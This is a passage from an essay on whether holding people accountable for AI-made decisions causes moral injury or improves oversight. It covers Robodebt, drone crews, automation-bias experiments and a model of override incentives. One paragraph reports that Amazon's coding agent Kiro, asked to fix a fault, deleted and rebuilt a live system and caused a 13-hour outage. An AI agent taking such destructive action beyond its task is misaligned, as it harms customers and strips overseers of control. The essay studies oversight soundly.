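Unlike the sub-postmasters, who were victims of a faulty system, staff at Australia's Department of Human Services had to apply one to other people. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records. Where the two differed and the recipient didn't supply better figures, it often spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

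Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. Averaging would record her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, though she earned nothing in those months. Under the older process, a compliance officer would normally have checked with her employer. Robodebt made her disprove the debt herself, perhaps with payslips from years before.

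The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in 2023. It found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging before the scheme began.

The commission also heard from frontline staff. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had written to the head of the department in early 2017 explaining how the system produced false debts. Others described the strain of facing frightened or angry people and warning managers who did not act. Staff could see what was wrong but had little power to fix it, which is close to Jameton's original description of moral distress. Some may have felt betrayed when they learned years later what the lawyers had said.

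Commissions take evidence from people who have something to tell them and don't survey a whole workforce, so nobody can tell from this evidence how many staff were distressed or for how long. Some may have believed that the debts were real and not been distressed at all.

Robodebt is the closer match for the baker's refusal, because the loan officer also passes on a harmful decision to somebody with less power. But averaging was a simple rule that an experienced officer could recognise as wrong after a few cases, while an AI agent may make a different mistake in each file. Taylor could describe the fault in a letter. The loan officer might not know that her files had anything in common, so she might feel less moral distress, at least until someone showed her the pattern.

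She would have harmed the baker, as Robodebt's staff harmed welfare recipients. If the bank then blamed her for the refusals, she would also be answering for a system's mistakes, as the sub-postmasters did.

### Drone crews and image analysts

Research on military drones offers better numbers. A drone's crew may sit thousands of miles from the people they watch and sometimes kill. Image analysts study the video and tell the crew or its commanders what they think it shows. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that distance often doesn't protect them. Crews may watch people closely through the sensors and have no way to help them. They also face no danger, so they may lack the sense of moral permission that soldiers get from fighting someone who could kill them.

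Most surveys have nevertheless found fairly low rates of mental illness. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. About 8.2% of the drone pilots and 6.0% of the others had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling. The difference was no longer significant once they adjusted for age, deployments and other factors.

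Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,094 drone operators for a 2014 study and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest PTSD. In their 2019 study of 715 operators, about 6% did. Operators who had experienced events such as seeing bystanders killed were at higher risk. In a 2015 survey of Air Force intelligence personnel, including image analysts, roughly 2% had probable PTSD, although general psychological distress was several times more common.

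These surveys could miss a good deal. Pilots can lose permission to fly if they report mental health problems, and the Air Force's own researchers ran much of this work. The surveys also looked mainly for PTSD. An analyst ashamed of having misidentified a family as fighters could have a moral injury without meeting the criteria for PTSD.

Even so, if about one drone operator in twenty has probable PTSD after work that includes killing, it would be surprising if refusing loans caused severe moral injury in a large share of bank staff. One reason for caution is that drone crews have training, clear rules and colleagues who share the responsibility, and many believe in the mission. A loan officer working to a quota may lack these protections. But she sees a one-page summary, while drone crews see a person's face or daily routine, so she has much less to remember.

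An image analyst's role is also nearly the reverse of hers, because the analyst gives a judgement to someone else, who decides, while she makes the formal decision after the agents have done the analysis. A crew member who fires on an analyst's advice is more like her, except that the advice comes from a person who can answer questions.

### Defending decisions that a machine made

The best evidence from present-day offices comes from *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), a study of a large German bank, a seed company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In all three, managers had handed a decision to an AI tool and left employees to explain the results.

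At the bank, consultants entered a customer's details into a tool and clicked "make a decision". They could not overrule the result. When a loan was refused, the tool displayed a page of reasons, which often made no sense to them. One consultant couldn't understand how a customer with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation".

Many consultants hid the page from customers, sometimes by not turning the screen, and made up an explanation, such as a new income threshold or a bad entry in the customer's credit history. In one meeting the researchers watched, a customer said he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted there must be something he didn't know about, and the customer answered, "Mhm, okay, weird." Other customers took their business elsewhere. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated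 Decisions* (2026), several customers noticed the staff's confusion and doubted that the staff understood the decision.

A consultant who values honesty might feel bad about inventing a reason for a refusal, because it is a lie, but Mayer and colleagues were studying professional authority, not guilt. The consultants talked about their fear that customers would see that consultants were no longer needed. One said that by admitting how much the bank relied on AI, "I am, in a way, rationalizing myself out of the equation." This worry about losing a job, and some pride in it, may be painful, but it isn't moral injury.

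The seed company's sorters fared better than the consultants. They used to judge seeds by sight and touch, until a machine took over the sorting. At first they did what the consultants had done, telling colleagues that a batch had failed because of its colour when they didn't know why the machine had rejected it. One said that not knowing made them feel "a bit stupid". But they dealt with the same supply chain managers every week, and the managers kept asking for better answers. The sorters learned to read the machine's images, ran small experiments on how the seeds grew, and eventually taught the managers. Their standing improved, even though they had no more power to overrule the machine than the consultants had.

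The recruiters were pleased with their tool from the start because its scores and graphs looked more objective than their own judgement of candidates, which senior managers had often dismissed.

Losing authority to a machine affects people differently. The bank's consultants usually saw a customer once or a few times over several years, and dissatisfied customers rarely argued. The sorters got constant feedback and had time to learn from it. The baker's officer, like the bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed, is closer to the consultants, although she can refuse to sign and they could not. All the systems Mayer and colleagues studied made predictions, and none were AI agents.

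### What clinicians fear

In interviews, clinicians mostly describe worries about the future. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) gave 42 American physicians imaginary cases in which AI helped diagnose or treat mental illness. The physicians worried about legal liability, bad advice, harm to patients and extra work. They also hoped that AI would take over some of the paperwork, which one family doctor thought caused more burnout than seeing patients.

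Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers. Some had used AI tools for clinical decisions, and others described what they expected. Accountability was one of eight main themes, and participants wanted clear procedures for it before they would trust AI.

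For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues asked 20 clinicians in Britain about a planned tool for patients with several long-term illnesses. Eighteen had little or no experience of AI in healthcare. The clinicians wanted the tool to show its reasons so that an experienced clinician could make the final decision.

According to Lawton and colleagues, this arrangement can turn a clinician into a liability sink. The clinicians' position was consistent, since they asked for the reasons along with the final say. Many professionals would rather answer for a decision they control than give up the decision. But a hospital could give them the final say without the reasons or the time to consider them.

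None of these interviews shows that fear of liability has made clinicians ill. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* studied clinicians actually using an AI tool, and compared patient assessments with and without its information. Clinicians reported better wellbeing and less mental effort when they had the information, especially if they had many assessments to do. The tool showed them more about a patient before the appointment, but they still did the assessment themselves. An agent that completed the assessment for a clinician to sign might have a different effect.

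### Tired of supervising

Supervising AI can also tire people without troubling them morally. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American workers. Around 14% of those who used AI at work reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing more of it than they could cope with. People whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported about 12% more mental fatigue than those whose jobs required little. People who used AI to take over repetitive tasks reported less burnout.

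The survey came from a consulting firm and relied on self-reported ratings collected at a single point in time. It is still the closest of these studies to the daily work of someone who runs several agents, and it found something more like overload than guilt.

Fatigue might make moral distress more likely, because a tired person is less able to do the work the way they think it should be done. The Romanian survey is consistent with that idea, but it is also consistent with distress adding to fatigue, since a nurse who is already upset about the quality of care may find each new alert harder to bear.

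### Do people who correct AI suffer moral injury?

In *The accountability vacuum*, the AIhub essay about people who quietly correct a system's errors while the AI gets the credit, Medsker and Virmani (2026) make the most direct claim about AI agents and moral injury. They count data annotators, content moderators and junior operators among these hidden workers, and argue that companies treat their error reports as more training data and not as professional opinions. They say this harm "compounds into what Shay termed moral injury".

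Their evidence for the hidden work is decent. They cite Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work*, which documents how much human labour supports apparently automatic services. For the psychological claim they cite only Shay's 1994 book about Vietnam veterans, which is not evidence about people who label data or check an agent's output. They offer no survey, interview or clinical record that shows moral injury in such workers.

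Medsker and Virmani also move away from Shay's definition, which is about betrayal. They describe institutions that force people to witness or take part in wrongs they can't prevent, which is closer to moral distress. A worker who corrects an error has often prevented a wrong. Doing this all day without credit is unfair and may make people bitter, but it doesn't obviously violate anyone's moral beliefs. The argument is stronger for workers who report a dangerous fault, see the company ignore it and then watch somebody get hurt.

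Content moderators are a special case because there is good reason to think the work harms some of them. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. But they complained mainly about having to look at violence and abuse, so the lawsuit doesn't show that correcting a machine without having authority over it is harmful in itself.

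Workers often have to deal with faults that other people designed. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort reports of AI failures at work. They linked 83% of the incidents they analysed to a mismatch between the system and what workers said they wanted from it, such as a simple system for a task that needed precision. They attributed about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks to developers. This attribution is indirect, because they surveyed AI engineers in general and not the people who had built the systems that failed. They also counted failures without asking how anyone felt about them.

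Medsker and Virmani describe one real case of blame after an agent's mistake. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a fault in a service that shows customers their costs. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but not when the agent did.

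The engineer may well have been in a moral crumple zone. But setting permissions is a form of control, and the size of the error depends on who chose them. Medsker and Virmani don't report whether the engineer felt guilty, betrayed or just annoyed. An interview with the engineer would be better evidence for their claim than anything they cite.

In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), several people who build AI describe a related problem, "ethical fatigue" from trying to uphold principles that their employers treat as less important than finishing the product. This sounds like moral distress, but because they work on the design, they have more influence over it than the officer who receives the finished summary.

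### Less guilt when a machine decides

Answering for a machine could also be easier on the conscience than making the decision alone. Hongmin Yan, a researcher quoted in UNSW's *When machines decide, who is responsible?* (2025), worries that employees will excuse unethical choices by saying "the AI suggested it". If they believe their own excuse, they may feel little guilt.

A laboratory study by Feier and colleagues suggested that people shed guilt more easily by delegating to machines. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied a related effect in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated the report to a machine and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit.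 Choosing "profit" let them cheat without telling a specific lie.

The experiment measured cheating but did not measure guilt, so it shows only that delegation made dishonesty easier. Like the study by Feier and colleagues, it applies more to the officer's manager than to her, because the manager can ask for faster files without telling anybody to guess who owes which debts.

Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel asked about guilt directly in *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019). Participants decided how to divide money between themselves and someone who had no say, sharing the decision with either another person or a computer. Those paired with a computer felt no more or less guilty or responsible than those paired with a person, and they weren't noticeably more selfish. Only a few euros were at stake, and the computer wasn't much like an AI agent, but this is the most direct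 test of the idea.

How people describe the machine may matter too. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,200 managers, in which calling an AI an "employee" lowered the accountability they assigned to individuals for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the share assigned to the AI by 8. If the loan officer's colleagues call the agents new members of the team, she may find it easier to think that an agent made the mistake. But accountability isn't the same as guilt, and a person can know that a colleague was at fault and still feel awful.

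Other results point in the opposite direction. In experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people took more responsibility for a team's mistake when their teammate was an AI. Faas and colleagues found that people overseeing drones felt less responsible for a crash only if they had a single action left.

Psychologists have studied the effects of distance from a victim for longer. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another man what they believed were electric shocks. About 65% gave the maximum shock when the man was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann later had some participants pass on the orders and others carry them out. Those who passed on the orders were about twice as likely to continue to the maximum, 54% against 28%.

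These results suggest that the officer will find it easier to sign than she would across a desk from the baker, because she never meets most applicants and another agent writes the letter. She may still feel bad about it afterwards. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and begged to stop while they kept obeying. Drone crews can follow orders from a great distance and still be troubled by what they saw.

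Not knowing about a harm may protect the officer better than being distant from it. In Litz and colleagues' model, an event can injure a person only if they notice that it conflicts with their morals. If complaints never reach the officer, she has no particular baker to feel guilty about. An accountability sink could keep her comfortable for years while the refusals continue. If an auditor then showed her a list of the people she had wrongly turned down, she would learn about all of them at once.

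## Does personal accountability improve oversight?

The baker's bank can reasonably argue that putting the loan officer's name on every letter gives her a reason to look for mistakes, because she will have to answer for them. If the letters carried only the bank's logo, she would have less to lose by signing all sixty files in a hurry.

Research on automation bias gives this argument some support. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In five of the nine, paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts working on tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. But experts also know more than online workers, so these studies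 can't separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of expertise.

Expertise doesn't always protect people much from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. No patient depended on these ratings, so the same radiologists might look more carefully in a hospital. Researchers would have to vary accountability to find out whether it makes the difference.

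### Experiments in flight simulators

Early research on automation bias distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't.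 Yet across all 100 events they did better, with an average of 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. An organisation can therefore gain from automation overall even if its staff get worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The loan officer formally answers for accuracy, but her manager looks at her file count every day. This experiment gives no reason to think that answering for speed would make her more careful.

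*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Professionals reacted differently in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which airline pilots flew simulated flights. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because most pilots already take the job seriously. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This comparison was made afterwards, so it may only show that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. Either way, it is easier for a bank to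 put an officer's name on a letter than to make her feel that the decision is hers.

All of this research used simple aids and short sessions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. An officer who checks carefully in her first week under a new policy may stop within a few months.

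### Answering for the method or for the result

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the broader research on judgement and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

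When people know what their audience wants, they may provide that instead of thinking harder. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, accountability could lead participants to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it wasn't the most accurate. The loan officer knows that her manager wants sixty files and trusts the agents, so signing is the easiest way to satisfy him.

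The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. Under outcome accountability, the bank judges the officer by whether her decisions turn out right. Under process accountability, it judges how she reached them. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. People who must explain their method search for information more thoroughly, match their confidence better to their accuracy and are less likely to keep funding a failing project because of what they have already spent. One explanation is that outcome accountability raises stress and requires people to get correct answers without showing them how.

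De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of information counted separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Reviewing a loan file involves both kinds of task. Checking that a company's name matches is simple, but whether an old debt matters depends on the rest of the file.

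Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary organisations. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know which method their evaluators preferred, so they had to think of one they could defend to anybody. A bank usually has a checklist. If it has a box for "court records reviewed", the officer can tick it after reading the summary. She would then be accountable for following a procedure that doesn't catch false matches.

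### Recent experiments with AI advice

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested what happens when physicians read different statements about who is responsible. Ninety-six licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases and then saw a diagnosis from ChatGPT. If they disagreed with it, they could revise their own. There were 24 physicians in each group:

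| Who was responsible, according to the instructions | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59% |
| The physician, fully | 60% |
| The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 50% |
| A "dynamic" arrangement, with reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 72% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, but the groups were small, and the result is compatible with anything from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of ten. The apparent harm from sharing responsibility equally could also be chance. The 12.5-point gain from the reminders is harder to attribute to chance, but Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible anyone felt, so the reminders may have worked by making people pause.

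This kind of reminder also appears only when someone disagrees with the AI, so physicians who agreed with it went straight to the next case, even if both were wrong. The loan officer would rarely trigger the reminder, because she sees the agents' recommendation before she has formed her own view. The experiment also tested a statement about responsibility more than the threat of real blame, since nobody in it could be sued or fired.

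An earlier experiment, *Check the box!* (2023), had a similar result. Participants chose job applicants with the help of a dashboard. They checked the system's output more if they had read that it could make errors, but not if they had read that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better applicants. For the officer, a note that the search agent sometimes picks the wrong company might be more useful than a note that she is responsible, because she would know what to check.

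Being judged can also make people less likely to follow good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could switch to an AI's answer after giving their own, and they knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Concern about how they would look to others led them to disregard its advice and do worse, even though no money depended on what the others thought.

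How well people correct an AI's mistake may depend on whether the mistake is too harsh or too generous. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas and colleagues (2026) gave teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from a person or an AI. According to PsyPost, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if the label named an AI. When the mark was too generous, the label made no difference. If loan officers react like these teachers, they would fail to fully correct an AI's wrong refusals.

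None of these experiments involved an AI agent that had already taken a hundred steps. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a trial that runs until December 2027, should at least separate some parts of accountability. Participants forecast product demand with an AI tool and are told that either they or a separate team will answer for its errors. A second experiment will vary who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI.

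### What the threat of blame can supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
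- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Blaming people can't give them causal power they lack. A factory worker with a broken stop button doesn't gain control of the robot when her manager threatens to fire her. The loan officer has some causal power because she can refuse to sign, but threatening her doesn't give her a say in the matching rule.

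Fear of blame might get her to open a file and so know more about it, but it can't give her time to review more than sixteen files a day. Sterz and colleagues think accountability may also improve attention, though it may add stress. They say oversight fails for lack of self-control when the work is so monotonous that a normal person's mind would wander.

Blame seems most likely to change intentions, but not always for the better. An officer who didn't care about false matches might start caring if one could keep her from being promoted. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must write a report after every override may stop overriding when they think they can't explain the decision well. An officer who stops for this reason cares more about avoiding an awkward conversation than about protecting the baker.

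They also summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. So on this account, the bank cannot make the officer an effective overseer just by declaring her responsible. It would first have to give her the power, knowledge and working conditions that make the declaration true.

A bank may also be able to encourage good intentions through the way it designs the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with research on job design and suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely. A badly designed job can have the opposite effect. Sterz and colleagues, for example, mention overseers who override a system just to feel needed.

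### A simple model of overriding

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a reviewer thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*. She would suffer a loss of *F* if she wrongly followed it and *V* if she wrongly overrode it. These losses cover harm to the reviewer, such as a reprimand or a lawsuit, but not harm to anyone else.

If she follows the AI, her expected cost is qF. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − q)V. Overriding is cheaper for her when qF > (1 − q)V, which is the same as

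q > V / (V + F).

With equal costs, she should override whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. Unequal costs move the threshold a long way:

| F (wrongly following) | V (wrongly overriding) | She overrides when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose she correctly puts the chance of an AI error at 60% in each of ten files. Overriding the AI on all ten would produce about four mistakes, and following it would produce about six. If she is blamed four times as heavily for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it, she follows it and makes the two extra mistakes. If the chance of error is 30% and her boss instead punishes wrongly following the AI four times as heavily, she overrides all ten and makes about seven mistakes instead of three. In both cases she judges the odds correctly but makes the worse choice to avoid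 blame, unless the harm to applicants and the bank is as uneven as the blame.

The officer's expected penalty for a mistake also depends on whether the bank discovers it. If she overrides a correct refusal, the borrower defaults and the bank notices. If she signs a wrong refusal, the applicant usually goes away, so the bank rarely finds out. Suppose the penalty for either mistake is 10 once discovered, but the bank discovers every default and only one wrong refusal in ten. Then V is 10, the expected value of F is 1, and she overrides only when she is more than 91% sure that the agents are wrong, even though the bank never decided to punish overriding more severely.

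Effort has the same effect. If every override requires a report that takes effort *e*, the threshold rises to (V + e)/(V + F). With F and V both at 10 and *e* at 4, it goes from 0.5 to 0.7. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

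Doubling both F and V doesn't move the threshold, so harsher blame alone won't make a reviewer override more or less. It can make her check more, which is what the bank wants. Suppose a file has a 2% chance of containing an error and F is 50. Signing it unread carries an expected penalty of 1, so she won't do a check that takes time and effort worth 2 on the same scale. If F rises to 150, the expected penalty is 3 and the check is worth doing. This is the simplest form of the argument for accountability, and it works as long as she has time for the check. Once she has no time left, more blame only makes her more afraid when she signs a file unread.

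### Deference and defensive practice at work

Some employers do penalize wrong overrides. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 about a sepsis alert she was fairly sure was false, because leukaemia can produce similar blood results. Nurses could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but they faced discipline if they were wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the system required. In the model, V was high and F was close to zero.

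The same year, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation. Managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and employees who missed the target could be disciplined or fired. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and didn't decide coverage. The reports are good evidence of pressure on staff, but they don't show how often managers carried out the threat.

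Worry about lawsuits might have a similar effect on doctors. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* argues that psychiatrists may defer more to AI when they are concerned about whether they can defend a decision, though it acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. The worry would be reasonable, given how mock jurors have treated physicians who rejected an AI's advice.

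In medicine without AI, fear of blame more often leads doctors to do too much. For a 2005 study, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 physicians in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had ordered a scan that the patient didn't clinically need. These are doctors' own accounts, given during a crisis over insurance prices, when they had a reason to complain about lawsuits.

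In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber avoided this problem by studying the US military, whose active-duty members couldn't sue over treatment in military hospitals, although their relatives could. Comparing patients with and without this right, they estimated that immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So defensive medicine is probably real, but much smaller in scale than a figure of 93% suggests.

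Radiology is similar. In a 2003 study, Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues found that American radiologists called back 12.5% to 14.4% of women in their early fifties for further tests after a first screening mammogram, depending on the programme, compared with 7.6% in the United Kingdom. The two countries found cancer at similar rates. Lawsuits may partly explain the higher American callback rate, but British radiologists also read more mammograms each and often work in pairs. In a survey by Joann Elmore and colleagues, more than half of the American radiologists said that worry about malpractice made them recommend biopsies more often, but those who worried more did not call back more patients. If an AI also flags the scan, a radiologist who dismisses the flag has more to fear from a jury, which could increase unnecessary callbacks.

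There is also field evidence that accountable staff can override a machine sensibly. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scored the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. The hotline workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the loan officer, they had information that didn't come from the algorithm, because they had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records.

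### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before a risky step, such as deleting a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. Users may be approving requests without checking them, or they may be reviewing them carefully and finding that most are harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 50 are harmful. One reviewer reads everything and refuses 70 requests, including 45 of the harmful ones. Another refuses 70 at random and stops three or four harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 93%. For tests of how people use AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) rightly recommends measuring both how many errors a person catches and how much correct output they leave alone. A bank that counts only overrides can't distinguish an officer who reviews requests carefully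 from one who occasionally refuses them to appear diligent.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Most were programmers using an agent on their own work, though, so they could see the results, unlike the loan officer, who doesn't see the baker's shop close.

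### Monitoring and the loss of skill

Even a reviewer with time and good intentions may slowly lose the ability to review. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to check that the machine does it well. The machine handles the routine work, and people lose skills they don't use. When something unusual happens, an operator who hasn't run the plant by hand for a year has to take over, out of practice and with little knowledge of what the plant has been doing recently.

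Bainbridge added that the first generation of operators could hide the problem because they had learned to do the job by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. At the bank, an officer who spent ten years reading court records may notice an odd judgment in a summary. A new officer who has only ever seen summaries hasn't learned to do this and has little chance to learn, so holding her more accountable for it doesn't help.

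A study of colonoscopies in Poland offers some modern evidence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors who had started using an AI that points out growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth, called an adenoma, in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes, such as a rise in workload, could explain part of the drop. Still, the AI had been in use for only a few months, and the doctors had done thousands of examinations.

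One reply to Bainbridge is that reviewers need different skills from operators and can learn them, as the seed sorters in Mayer and colleagues' study did. Baum and colleagues base their case for oversight in advance partly on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's work, which includes planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. That answers Bainbridge only if the reviewer gets to do all of these tasks, and the loan officer does little besides monitoring.

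### Can required oversight make a flawed system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He thinks requiring it can therefore do harm. For example, an agency may want to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes, and answer critics by promising that an official will review every decision. If the promise ends the dispute but the official misses most of the mistakes, the agency goes on using a system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

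Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* also warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". The officer's signature would be an example if the directors of the baker's bank approved the agents only because a person would sign every letter.

Sterz and colleagues partly answer this objection. They describe the research on human oversight as mixed, with several cases in which operators caught a machine's errors and growing knowledge of what helps operators do so. Hotline workers in Allegheny County also caught such errors. Oversight can be useful even when it catches few errors, because it gives a refused applicant somebody to call. If governments dropped the requirement for human oversight, some agencies would keep the flawed algorithm and save the official's salary.

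Green isn't asking them simply to drop it, however. He wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. This seems right, and the baker's bank could run such a test cheaply. It could slip some files with known false matches into an officer's normal workload and count how many she stops. If she stops two out of twenty, the directors learn that she misses most false matches before they rely on her signature.

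### What blame does to error reports

Suppose the loan officer realises in June that a loan refusal she signed in March was based on another firm's debts. If she reports it, the bank could look for other victims of the same matching rule. But the report would also record her own mistake, so reporting would harm only her and mostly benefit strangers.

In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of hospital nursing teams in which the better-led teams appeared to make more medication errors. She suggested that their members felt freer to report errors, so a team with few recorded errors might just have been afraid to report them. In a 2018 survey by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, an average of 47% of hospital staff gave positive answers to questions about whether their hospital avoided punishing people for mistakes, the lowest score of any topic.

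Fear keeps some people from reporting problems, but others don't see that there is anything to report. In 2012, US government inspectors found that hospital staff had reported only 14% of events that harmed patients. For about 62% of all events, hospital administrators said that staff hadn't seen the event as something to report. An officer who thinks of a false match as an ordinary nuisance won't report it either, even at a bank that never punishes anyone. Blame-free reporting schemes remove the penalty for speaking up, but somebody also has to explain what is worth reporting.

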